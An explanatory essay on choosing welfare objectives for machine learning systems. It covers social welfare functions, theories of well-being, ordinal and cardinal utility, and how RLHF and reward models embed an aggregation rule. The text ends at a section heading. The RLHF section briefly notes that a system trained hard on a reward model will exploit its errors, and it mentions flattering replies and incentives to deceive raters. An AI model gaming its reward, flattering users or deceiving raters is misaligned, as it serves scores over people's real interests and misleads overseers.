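# Choosing a welfare objective for a machine learning system: measuring intensity and comparing people

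## What a welfare objective is and how a trained system acquires one

A welfare objective is a quantity that represents how well a group of people fare, and that developers train or program a machine learning system to increase. It combines a measure of each person's situation with a rule that uses those measures to rank outcomes for the group. Utilitarian welfare economics, which judges policies by the total welfare they produce, had a version of both more than a century ago. Economists and philosophers have criticized it for nearly as long, and much the same objections apply to training an AI system on many people's judgements.

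Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, whatever theory of a good life one adopts. Utility is a number that represents a person's preferences. If she prefers x to y, x gets the higher number. Whether that number also measures her welfare is disputed. Economists call utility ordinal when only the order of the numbers matters, so that scoring three options 3, 2 and 1 describes the same preferences as scoring them 100, 2 and 1. They call it cardinal when the sizes of the differences matter too, as with temperature. The zero point and unit of a temperature scale are arbitrary, but the rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice the rise from 20°C to 25°C, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

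### Three people, three policies, and rules for choosing

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share an AI assistant, which must adopt one of three policies, A, B or C. Each person rates each policy from 0 to 100.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 55 | 0 |
| Ben | 100 | 55 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 205 | 100 |

B has the highest total, by five points. But A would win a majority vote against either B or C, because Ana and Ben would outvote Chloe both times.

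The Pareto criterion is the least demanding way to rank the policies. Under it, a change is an improvement if it makes every member of the group better off (a common variant requires only that somebody gains and nobody loses). It would rule out a fourth policy that the three members rated 50, 50 and 90, because all of them prefer B. It cannot rank A, B and C against each other, because every switch between them makes someone worse off.

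To go further one needs a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for a group from the utilities or preferences of its members. The general form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives it, is

W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)),

where x is an outcome and Uᵢ(x) is the utility of person i in that outcome. Everything of interest lies in the choice of W. The utilitarian choice is the sum:

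W(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + Uₙ(x).

For a group of fixed size the average gives the same ranking. The maximin rule looks only at whoever is worst off:

W(x) = min{U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)}.

Economists began to take maximin seriously after the philosopher John Rawls defended a similar principle, though his applied to basic goods such as income and liberties rather than to utilities. A maximin ranking depends only on the worst-off person's utility, so A and C tie at 0 in the table. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, which puts A (0, 100, 100) above C (0, 0, 100).

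The product of utilities comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed it in 1950 as a solution to bargaining between two parties. Written for n people, it is

W(x) = (U₁(x) − d₁) × (U₂(x) − d₂) × … × (Uₙ(x) − dₙ),

where dᵢ is what person i gets if the parties fail to agree. It falls somewhere between the sum and maximin. It also has a property that they lack: one can change the zero point and the unit of any single person's utility without changing the ranking. Multiply all of Chloe's ratings by ten and every product grows tenfold, so the order stays as it was. The price is a heavy dependence on the fallback. If failure to agree would leave each person with 0, then A and C both score zero, however happy A makes Ana and Ben, and B scores 55 × 55 × 95 = 287,375.

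All three formulas select B, but the sum would have selected A if Chloe had rated B at 89 instead of 95, which would have lowered B's total to 199. The other two formulas would still have selected B. Every number in the table is an assumption, and the following sections test these assumptions.

### From Bentham and Pigou to the ordinalists

The sum is the rule with the longest history in economics. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, judged laws by the balance of pleasure over pain, and the nineteenth-century economists who followed him treated utility as a quantity that could in principle be measured and added. Arthur Cecil Pigou, a Cambridge economist, built a theory of policy on that idea. According to *On Pigou's Wealth and Welfare* (2017), he held in his 1912 book *Wealth and Welfare* that welfare includes only states of consciousness and can be greater or lesser.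 He used "economic welfare" for the part connected with income measurable by "the measuring rod of money."

In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou applied the method to redistribution. He argued that if a relatively rich man gives up income to a relatively poor man "of similar temperament", the transfer satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones, and so must raise total satisfaction, provided that national income does not shrink. The argument assumes diminishing utility, meaning that each further pound adds less than the one before. It also depends on the two men having similar temperaments. Pigou conceded that if the rich were inherently capable of more satisfaction from a given income, the conclusion would be "seriously doubtful". He replied that such differences come largely from upbringing and habit, and that they fade once the poor have had the higher income for some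 time, especially once a new generation has grown up with it. The reply is plausible as social psychology, but it is not based on a measurement of anyone's satisfaction.

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins denied that science could support comparisons of welfare between people. A younger generation of economists, the ordinalists, tried to do without them and kept only the order of each person's preferences. This left them with little more than the Pareto criterion, which doesn't count a change as an improvement if it hurts anyone, and most public policies hurt someone. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks therefore extended the criterion with compensation tests. On Kaldor's test, a change is an improvement if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose. On Hicks's, it is an improvement if the losers could not have paid the gainers to give it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy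 describes two problems with these tests. A single test can rank each of two situations above the other, and if nobody actually pays the compensation, the losers remain worse off.

Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, who introduced the formula W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), wanted to build complete social judgements from ordinal preferences and openly stated ethical principles. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 made this seem unlikely to succeed, although Samuelson never accepted that it applied to his project. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) states the theorem's conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings and return a complete and consistent social ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking must do the same. The social order of two options may depend only on how individuals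 order those two. With three or more options, only dictatorships, in which one person's preference always prevails, meet all of these conditions. In the table, the last condition means that the choice between A and B can depend only on the fact that two people prefer A and one prefers B, and not on the gaps of 45 and 95 points.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen responded in 1970 by allowing information about utilities to be used again. According to the encyclopedia, this "essentially amounts to going back to old welfare economics", and I don't see how the later literature escapes the old difficulties.

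Five criticisms in particular remain unresolved, and each concerns an assumption behind the table. The ratings are subjective, so they record what Ana, Ben and Chloe feel or want, which may differ from what makes their lives go well. Treating Ana's 55 as a little over halfway between her worst policy and her best assumes cardinal utility. Adding her ratings to Chloe's assumes that welfare can be compared between people, with a point of Ana's worth a point of Chloe's. Inferring the ratings from what the three choose assumes that they are rational choosers, who pick what is good for them. Finally, limiting the table to three rows assumes that no one else is affected.

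### Objectives that a designer writes down

A designer can give a system a welfare objective by writing it down. Software that allocates donor organs might score each possible allocation by the years of life it is expected to add. For a food bank, the score might be meals delivered, with more weight on the hungriest districts. The program then searches for the allocation with the highest score. Critics can inspect both ingredients of the objective, and one who prefers maximin to the sum can point to the line of code that should change.

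To get this clarity, the designer must find a measurable substitute for welfare and fix the weights in advance. Cost–benefit analysis, a written objective long used in public policy, shows how these choices can go wrong. Its common form adds up what people are willing to pay for a change. A rich person will usually pay more than a poor one for the same benefit, so the total gives the rich more weight, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. More careful versions weight these amounts or replace the total with an explicit social welfare function.

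Nobody knows how to write down the whole objective for a chat assistant, which may receive any request. People are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for the move from specified objectives to learned ones. Some methods combine the two. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to compare outputs. These comparisons replace human ones in training. The principles are explicit, but someone or something still has to decide what happens when two of them conflict.

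### Objectives learned from human judgements

The best-known method of the learned kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour to raise a numerical score, and in RLHF that score comes from human judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the standard procedure for language models. Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on a small set of good example answers. The result serves as the reference model for the later steps.

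Next, developers collect comparisons. The model produces two outputs for the same prompt, and an annotator (a person whose judgements help train the system) picks the better one. Developers sometimes ask for a ranking of several outputs instead and split it into pairs. They commonly tell annotators what to look for, such as helpfulness or lack of bias, so a choice may not reflect what would be best for the annotator.

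To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. In the notation of Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, a person with utility u picks x over y with probability

P(x over y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero into one half. The parameter β is the choice precision, which measures how reliably choices follow utility. (Gölz and colleagues call it temperature, although a higher value here means less randomness.) If β is 0.05 per rating point, Ana, who rates A 45 points above B, picks A about 90 per cent of the time. Chloe, who rates C only five points above B, picks C about 56 per cent of the time. As β rises, both probabilities approach 100 per cent, and it becomes harder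 to tell from the frequencies which of the two cares more.

Developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which gives each output a score r. They do this by maximum likelihood: among the scores that the network can produce, they look for those that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice this means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

−log σ(r(chosen output) − r(rejected output)).

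The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen output scores two points higher and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so the comparisons that the current scores get wrong affect the fit most. If there were only two outputs and annotators had preferred the first in 90 of 100 comparisons, the best fit would be a gap of log(90/10), or about 2.2. The data don't determine the level of the scores, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every gap unchanged. The fit also doesn't separate β from u, because it estimates only their product, r.

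Most of the outputs that the reward model will go on to score are ones that no annotator has seen. Halpern and colleagues note that it has to generalise in several directions at once, to new outputs, to new prompts, and from the annotators to a wider population of users. It will make mistakes, and a system trained hard enough on its scores will find them. The last stage therefore rewards high scores and penalises distance from the reference model. For a given prompt, developers look for the policy π, meaning the probabilities with which the system gives each possible output, that maximises

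average r under π − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rawat uses λ where much of the RLHF literature writes β, which can be confused with choice precision. In the ideal solution, π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ). If the reference model gives two outputs equal probability and their scores differ by one point, the trained system favours the higher-scoring output by about 7 to 1 when λ = 0.5 and by roughly 22,000 to 1 when λ = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a small error in the scores can therefore make one output nearly certain.

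Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rewrites the reward in terms of π and π_ref, so developers can train the system directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In the setting that Gölz and colleagues analyse, DPO is equivalent to RLHF.

### Where the combining rule sits

An objective learned in this way still contains a rule for combining people's preferences, even if nobody chose it. The standard procedure pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward to them, as if they all came from a single person, whom Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user". Researchers often set a utilitarian target for this reward. Gölz and colleagues judge methods by the average utility they achieve, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) holds that a reward model should represent the sum of users' utilities. When annotators disagree, pooled comparisons do not in general lead to that target.

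Other designs learn a reward for each person or group and combine the rewards by an explicit formula. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) uses a family of rules with one adjustable parameter, ranging from the utilitarian rule to a leximin-like rule in the limit. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) works mainly with Nash's product and compares it with the average and with the welfare of the worst-off party. The statistical rate of learning is the same for all of them, so on that analysis designers have no technical reason to default to the sum. The input is a harder problem, because comparisons determine each party's reward only up to an added constant, and the minimum across parties depends on those constants. Ana's and Chloe's choices between outputs do not show when the two are equally well off, so a designer has to decide what counts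 as equal welfare for them before applying maximin to their learned rewards.

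## What is being measured: pleasure, satisfied preferences or reported well-being

Chloe's rating of 95 for policy B could record how pleasant she would find life under B, how strongly she prefers B to the other policies, or how well she thinks her life would go. All three make her welfare depend on her own feelings, wants or judgements, while other theories allow that she may be mistaken about her welfare. A designer has to pick an account before collecting data, because a policy can do well on one and badly on another, and more ratings from Chloe won't show which account is right.

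### Accounts of welfare and the cases that separate them

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) divides theories of well-being into three kinds. Most philosophers still use this division, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes and criticises it. On hedonistic theories, what is best for someone is what would make their life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is what would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Social scientists often use a further measure, people's own evaluations of their lives, collected through survey questions about life satisfaction.

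Bentham's hedonism measures the value of an experience by its duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* tests this with a choice between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels faint pleasure and can live as long as one likes. If only duration and intensity count, a long enough oyster life must be better than the human one, yet many people would refuse it at any length. John Stuart Mill's answer is that some pleasures are of higher quality. But if a pleasure is better because it is noble, its value seems to depend on something other than its pleasantness.

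Robert Nozick's experience machine is a harder case for hedonists. The machine gives its user the experiences she values most, such as writing a great novel, and she doesn't know that she is plugged in. Hedonists must hold that she is as well off as someone who has the same experiences while really writing one. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things, not only to feel as if they are doing them. Hedonists can reply that this intuition may be useful even if it is false. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people absorbed in a book or a game, so it helps to believe that such activities matter in themselves. That would explain why people have the intuition even if hedonism is correct, but it gives no independent reason to accept hedonism.

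On the preference account, the woman in the machine is worse off, since she wanted to write a novel and hasn't written one. Economists adopted this account for the more practical reason that they could observe choices but not pleasure. But people can want things that do them no good. In one of Parfit's cases, a drug gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and the supply is free and unlimited. Someone who starts taking it will satisfy many desires, yet she has no reason to start. Preference theorists can respond by giving priority to preferences about one's life as a whole, including the preference not to become an addict. Economists have met the same problem. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a set of course notes on preference data, cites Albert Hirschman's point that people have preferences about their own preferences.

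Preferences can also rest on ignorance. A monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either life. Some preference theorists therefore ask what a person would want if he knew all the facts. Even that may not be enough. John Rawls imagines a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If she is informed and isn't ill, a preference theorist has to accept that counting grass is the best life for her.

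A person's evaluation of her life can diverge from her feelings. A junior doctor may spend most of a year tired and anxious and still judge that her life is going very well. This account resembles the preference theory that counts only preferences about one's life as a whole, and some philosophers think the two are the same. It leaves out anyone who cannot form such a judgement. A baby in pain is badly off although it has no opinion about its life. (Whether a step from 5 to 6 on a satisfaction scale equals a step from 7 to 8 is a separate problem.)

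Objective list theorists can say that the grass-counter lacks friendship or knowledge, and that this is bad for her even if she never minds. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach, share their doubts about relying on what people feel or want, but assess what a person is able to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but a capability measure distinguishes them because only the person fasting could have eaten. Such a measure comes closer to measuring a person's opportunities than her welfare, since people with excellent opportunities can still have bad lives.

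### Contented deprivation, costly tastes and a stranger on a train

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster observes that people often stop wanting what they cannot have, without deciding to. A measure of satisfied preferences will then rise even though their circumstances haven't improved. If a person's situation doesn't become acceptable just because she has adjusted her wants to it, the measure is a bad guide to policy.

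Sen applied the point to poverty and Nussbaum to women in India. Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which nearly half of the widowers and almost none of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although the widows were generally more deprived. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a village without reliable clean water who had not seen their condition as a wrong until a government programme showed them other possibilities.

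The objection applies to felt contentment and life evaluations as well as preferences. Even a small amount of adaptation can change which policy a group chooses. Suppose Chloe rates policy A at 0 because the assistant would barely work in her language. If years of bad service had taught her to expect little, she might rate it at 10. A's total would then be 210, enough to beat B.

Some adaptation is healthy. People who become disabled or grow old often take up new aims and live well by them, and Elster distinguished deliberately reshaping one's desires from having them change without one's awareness. Hedonists can add that hunger and illness hurt whatever people say in surveys, so the objection counts more against measuring reports of feelings than against measuring the feelings themselves. Preference theorists can reply by using the preferences Chloe would have if she knew what better service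 was like. This works when the only problem is ignorance. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that preferences can also change in response to oppressive or addictive surroundings without the person becoming any more or less informed. To set such preferences aside, one needs to know which surroundings are oppressive. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that every method of correcting or "laundering" preferences relies on value judgements from outside the preference framework.

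Ronald Dworkin's 1981 problem of expensive tastes concerns people who are hard to please. In his example, Louis deliberately cultivates a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret, after which ordinary food leaves him less satisfied than his neighbours. If justice required equal welfare, Louis would have a claim to extra money. Dworkin thought it obvious that he has none, and concluded that a just society should equalise resources instead. Unlike equal welfare, maximising the sum of utilities often favours people who get more satisfaction from the same amount of money. But someone who becomes harder to please can still change which policy has the highest sum. If Ben taught himself to be disappointed by B and rated it at 45 instead of 55, its total would fall to 195. A would win, and Chloe's rating of the chosen policy would drop from 95 to 0.

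G. A. Cohen replied that it matters whether people could have avoided their tastes, and that those who couldn't may deserve compensation. Someone who takes welfare to be satisfaction can also accept Dworkin's verdict and deny that it refutes the measure. On this view, Louis is worse off on ordinary food, but that doesn't settle what others owe him. That seems right, but it moves the difficulty to the combining rule, which would have to treat cultivated tastes differently from unavoidable ones, and a table of ratings doesn't show how Ben acquired his tastes.

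Parfit used the example of a stranger on a train to test whether every satisfied preference makes a person better off. You meet someone who appears to have a fatal disease, feel sympathy, and strongly want her to recover. You never meet again, and years later she is cured without your knowing. On an unrestricted preference account, her cure improves your life, which is hard to believe. One can limit the account to preferences about one's own life, but the boundary is unclear. A father's desire to have brought up his children well, for example, is partly about him and partly about them. Another option is to count a satisfied preference only if the person learns that it has been satisfied. But then someone who wants her friends to like her loses nothing if they secretly despise her, as long as she never finds out.

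### The charge of paternalism

An objective account handles adaptation easily, because if the assistant barely works in Chloe's language, that counts against A whatever rating she gives. Critics object that such accounts are élitist, because on these accounts things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them, and that they encourage officials to overrule people for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several replies. The list of goods can include autonomy. A hybrid theory can hold that friendship or knowledge benefits a person only if she also wants or enjoys it. And a person can accept any theory of what is good for people while also accepting a strict rule against imposing it on them.

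The hybrid theory gives up much of the advantage over subjective accounts, since it implies that a woman who has learned not to want an education would gain nothing from one. Separating a theory from its enforcement is also harder in a trained system than in philosophy. If developers put knowledge in the objective, the system will push knowledge on users unless a separate constraint stops it. Aiming at opportunities reduces the problem, because an assistant can make a good explanation available and leave the user free to ignore it. Somebody still has to choose which opportunities matter, but a designer who uses Chloe's answers also has to choose which ones to count.

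### What the feedback signals record

Annotators in RLHF usually judge replies to someone else's question. If Ana compares two answers to a stranger's question about tax, neither answer benefits her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement: she assesses how good each reply is as an answer, not how good it would be for her or for anyone's life overall. OpenAI told the annotators for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, to consider whether outputs were helpful, honest and harmless. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that their feedback went into a single reward signal, which does not distinguish a deep moral commitment from a superficial liking.

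The instructions also affect what the judgement expresses. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own views to new cases, provide evidence about a fact or about community opinion, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Annotators asked "Which best fits company policy?" are applying the designers' view, while those asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" are giving evidence about other people. Annotators asked whether the system should be able to produce an output at all are closer to legislators. The role affects how developers should treat disagreement. Testing annotators against the designers' own answers makes sense if they stand in for the designers, but not if they represent a population whose members disagree.

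None of these roles requires an annotator to report how her own life is going. Developers could learn something about preference satisfaction by asking a representative sample of people which output they would want for themselves, but they would still have to specify which preferences they meant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. These answers may be good evidence about the users' immediate welfare, but they are poor evidence about whether the users think, all things considered, that developers should release such a model.

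A thumbs-up at least comes from the person who asked the question, but it records her approval at the moment of reading, and she may approve of flattering advice that she regrets within a week. A hedonist would also need to know how strong the satisfaction was and how long it lasted, which the click doesn't record. Star ratings add degrees, but they are also affected by adaptation, because people tend to rate a service against what they expected of it. If Chloe is used to bad service, she may give four stars to a reply that Ana would give two.

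Time spent is an even less direct measure of welfare. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many papers on recommender systems assume that the item users are most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding. Parfit's drug would score well on a measure of engagement. Time spent shows at most that something held a person's attention, and the reason could be pleasure, habit, confusion or a slow interface.

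Better measures exist for each account. Researchers can ask people at random moments how they feel, ask them about their lives before and after several months of using an assistant, or test whether a student can later solve problems without help. Developers presumably train on comparisons and clicks because these methods are slow and because it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to one reply among thousands.

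### Role norms as an alternative to preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the name "preferentism" to a cluster of four theses that they find behind most alignment research:

1. People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
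3. A system aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of her preferences.
4. A system aligned with many people maximises the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

They object to the descriptive thesis on the grounds that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale. Someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country where she has material security but no political freedom may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. A utility function has to rank one above the other or score them the same. They also object to expected utility as a standard, arguing that a rational agent needn't rank every pair of options and that the theory gives no guidance on which preferences are worth having. A system that serves one person also has to decide what to do when her preferences change or conflict.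 When a system serves a group, they argue, any comparison of one person's gains with another's needs a moral justification that utility theory doesn't provide.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead train a system to meet the norms of its social role. A good assistant would help a user think through hard choices without presuming to know what she wants or which answer is best, put her values ahead of a passing request, and refuse to harm other people. The people affected would negotiate these norms, and where no real agreement exists, designers would ask what those people would agree to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They also hold that RLHF already trains systems on role norms, under a misleading description. If they are right, much of current practice can continue, but designers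 can no longer treat the reward model's output as an estimate of anyone's welfare.

To choose between two negotiated norms for an assistant, the negotiators still need some view of what each would do to the people affected, and therefore of what is good for them. People would also bring their existing preferences to the negotiation, and *Position* (2026), a workshop paper that also rejects aggregated preferences as a target, warns that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies toward dysfunction.

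*The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) defends preference-based methods by comparing RLHF to work on justice that tries to reduce evident wrongs without first describing a perfectly just society. Annotators can recognise that one reply is less hateful or less misleading than another, and developers can use those judgements to improve a model step by step. In a 2026 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison treats the lack of fixed principles as a strength when values conflict. These are good arguments for using comparisons to remove obvious harms, but they help less with the choice between B and A, where the five-point margin depends on what the ratings mean.

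The other answer comes from research on assistance games, in which a system tries to satisfy a person's preferences without being certain what they are. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this uncertainty gives an assistant reason to ask questions, and that the approach removes the incentive to deceive that arises when high ratings are the goal. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being uncertain about which utility function a person has still assumes that she has one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) partly meets that objection, since it keeps human preferences as the only objective but argues that they may be incomplete. A system designed this way could let Chloe decide between B and C if she cannot rank them. But a designer who wants to add up the column for B still needs a number from her.

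## Ordinal and cardinal utility: when the size of a difference means something

Adding Chloe's 95 for policy B to Ana's 55 and Ben's 55 makes sense only if the ratings are cardinal. Ordinal ratings show only the order in which each person ranks the policies, so their sum is meaningless.

### Three kinds of scale

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how far one can change their numbers without losing any information.

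| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function f(u) | order | hardness of minerals, ranked by which scratches which |
| Interval | a·u + b, with a > 0 | order and ratios of differences | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | a·u, with a > 0 | all of these, and ratios of the numbers themselves | mass |

Cardinal utility is an interval scale. Chloe rates policies A, B and C at 0, 95 and 100, so her step from A to B is 19 times her step from B to C. If she doubles every rating and adds 10, she gets 10, 200 and 210, and the ratio is still 19. If she instead squares the original ratings and divides by 100, she gets 0, 90.25 and 100. The order stays the same, but the ratio falls to about 9.

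A majority vote and the Pareto criterion need only ordinal information, but a sum of ratings needs cardinal information. Suppose Chloe's rating of B drops from 95 to 40. She still ranks C first, B second and A last, and nobody else's ranking changes, so A still wins its votes against B and C. But B's total falls from 205 to 150, and A now has the highest total, with 200. A and B would tie if Chloe rated B at 90. A designer who knows only how the three people rank the policies can't tell whether her rating is above or below 90, and therefore can't tell which policy has the highest total.

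Summing ratings across a fixed group doesn't require a ratio scale, since adding 50 to all of Chloe's ratings raises every total by 50 and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The sum does require points that are comparable between people, which information about Chloe alone can't establish.

### The case for doing without intensities

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto proposed in the early 1900s that economists could leave the measurement of pleasure alone. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen worked out a theory of consumer demand on that basis. They assumed that a shopper with a fixed budget buys whichever affordable bundle she ranks highest. What she buys then depends on her marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of one good that she would give up for a little more of another. If u(x, y) represents her preferences over quantities x and y, this rate is

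(∂u/∂x) / (∂u/∂y).

If we replace u with any increasing function of it, f(u), the chain rule multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, f′(u), which cancels. The rate stays the same, and so does every prediction about her purchases.

Suppose a shopper has £12 to spend on apples at £1 each and melons at £2 each, and her utility is u = x·y, where x is the number of apples and y is the number of melons. Her best purchase is six apples and three melons. Taking the logarithm of u gives log x + log y, and her best purchase stays the same. But under the first formula each extra apple adds as much utility as the last, while under the second it adds less. Pigou's argument for redistribution assumed diminishing utility, and no record of purchases like these could confirm or refute that assumption.

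Lionel Robbins concluded that if the task of economics is to explain how people act when resources are scarce, a stable order of preferences is enough. Economists would then not need measures of feeling, which he thought were impossible anyway.

This is convincing as a point about explanation, because a theory shouldn't include a quantity that makes no difference to its predictions. But these predictions are about one person choosing among options whose outcomes are certain. A quantity can exist even when a particular task doesn't require it, just as runners have times even though race officials need only the order of finish to award the medals. Whether Ana and Ben should give up A for Chloe's sake is a different question from what any of them will buy, and the sizes of their gains and losses could bear on it even if we can never infer them from what people buy.

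Ordinalists can reply that a judgement based on a quantity nobody can observe is only the opinion of the person making it. That is a fair criticism of a designer who makes up the numbers in the table. It has less force if something other than shopping responds to intensity. In 1955 Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet showed that a person's comparisons of differences would do, if she made them consistently. Chloe might say that moving from A to B matters more to her than moving from B to C, and enough answers of this kind determine an interval scale. A strict ordinalist will object that no choice of hers could show such an answer to be wrong. Choices between gambles avoid this objection. (How often a person picks one option over another, and what she would pay for it, are further possible sources, with problems of their own.)

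### Cardinal utility from choices between lotteries

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard derivation in the 1940s, in their book on the theory of games. They considered a person's preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Their theorem, in its usual modern form, has four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
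2. Transitivity: if L is at least as good to her as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N.
3. Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, then for some probability p she is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
4. Independence: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers a chance of L to the same chance of M when the rest of the lottery is the same in both cases. If she is indifferent between L and M, she stays indifferent.

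If her preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery that gives outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … has expected utility p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + ….

One can construct the function by giving Chloe's worst policy, A, a rating of 0 and her best, C, a rating of 100, then asking her to choose between B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. She might choose B when p is 50 per cent and the lottery when p is 99 per cent. By continuity, she is indifferent at some value of p in between. By independence, there is only one such value, because a higher chance of C is always better for her. That value, as a percentage, is B's rating. On this reading, Chloe's 95 in the table means that she is indifferent between B and a 95 per cent chance of C with a 5 per cent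 chance of A. Ana's 55 means that she is indifferent between B and a 55 per cent chance of A with a 45 per cent chance of C.

Independence also lets us replace B with its equivalent inside a larger lottery, so a coin toss between B and C is as good to Chloe as a 97.5 per cent chance of C and a 2.5 per cent chance of A. Every lottery over the three policies reduces in the same way to a chance of C and otherwise A, and she prefers the one with the larger chance of C. On the 0–100 scale, the percentage chance of C is the lottery's expected utility.

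The same reasoning shows how much freedom remains in the numbers. Suppose another function v also ranks lotteries correctly by its expected value. Since B is as good to Chloe as the 95–5 lottery,

v(B) = 0.95 · v(C) + 0.05 · v(A).

Once someone has picked numbers for A and C, the number for B follows. Any such v must therefore be a positive affine transformation of u, meaning that v = a·u + b for some positive a. The squared ratings do not have this form. They value B at 90.25, which is less than the value they give to a 92 per cent chance of C with an 8 per cent chance of A, but Chloe would turn that lottery down in favour of B.

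Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to temperature, which people could at first only rank and which thermometers later placed on an interval scale. Like the ordinalists, they use only an order of preferences, but they include preferences over lotteries, which makes the order more informative. To choose between A and B by the sum, a designer has to find out whether Chloe's point of indifference is above 90 per cent, and a few well-chosen questions could settle that.

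The answers will only be as good as the axioms, and people often violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case in 1953. Many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of one million removed from each option, so independence requires anyone who prefers the guaranteed million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of one million too.

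One explanation is that people find certainty especially attractive. If Chloe does, she will give up a certain B only for a very high chance of C, and questions in which B is also uncertain could produce a lower number. Defenders of independence regard it as a standard for rational preferences, and think that people who notice the conflict should revise one of their choices. A designer still has to work with the answers people actually give, and a bias of six points in Chloe's answers would be enough to change the winner. People also disagree about whether a number that depends on attitudes to risk measures welfare, and one of the main arguments for adding up welfare depends on the answer.

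RLHF needs cardinal information for a similar reason, since a system's policy is a lottery over outputs and training raises its average score. Suppose one system's replies always score 1.1, while another's score 0 half the time and 2 the other half. The reliable system has the higher average, 1.1 against 1. Squaring the scores leaves the order of the replies unchanged, but the averages become 1.21 and 2, so the erratic system now has the higher average. Training with a reward model that ranks every pair of replies correctly can therefore still produce the wrong system. Annotators almost never compare lotteries over replies, so the sizes of the gaps between scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model.

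### Whether rescaling can reverse survey results

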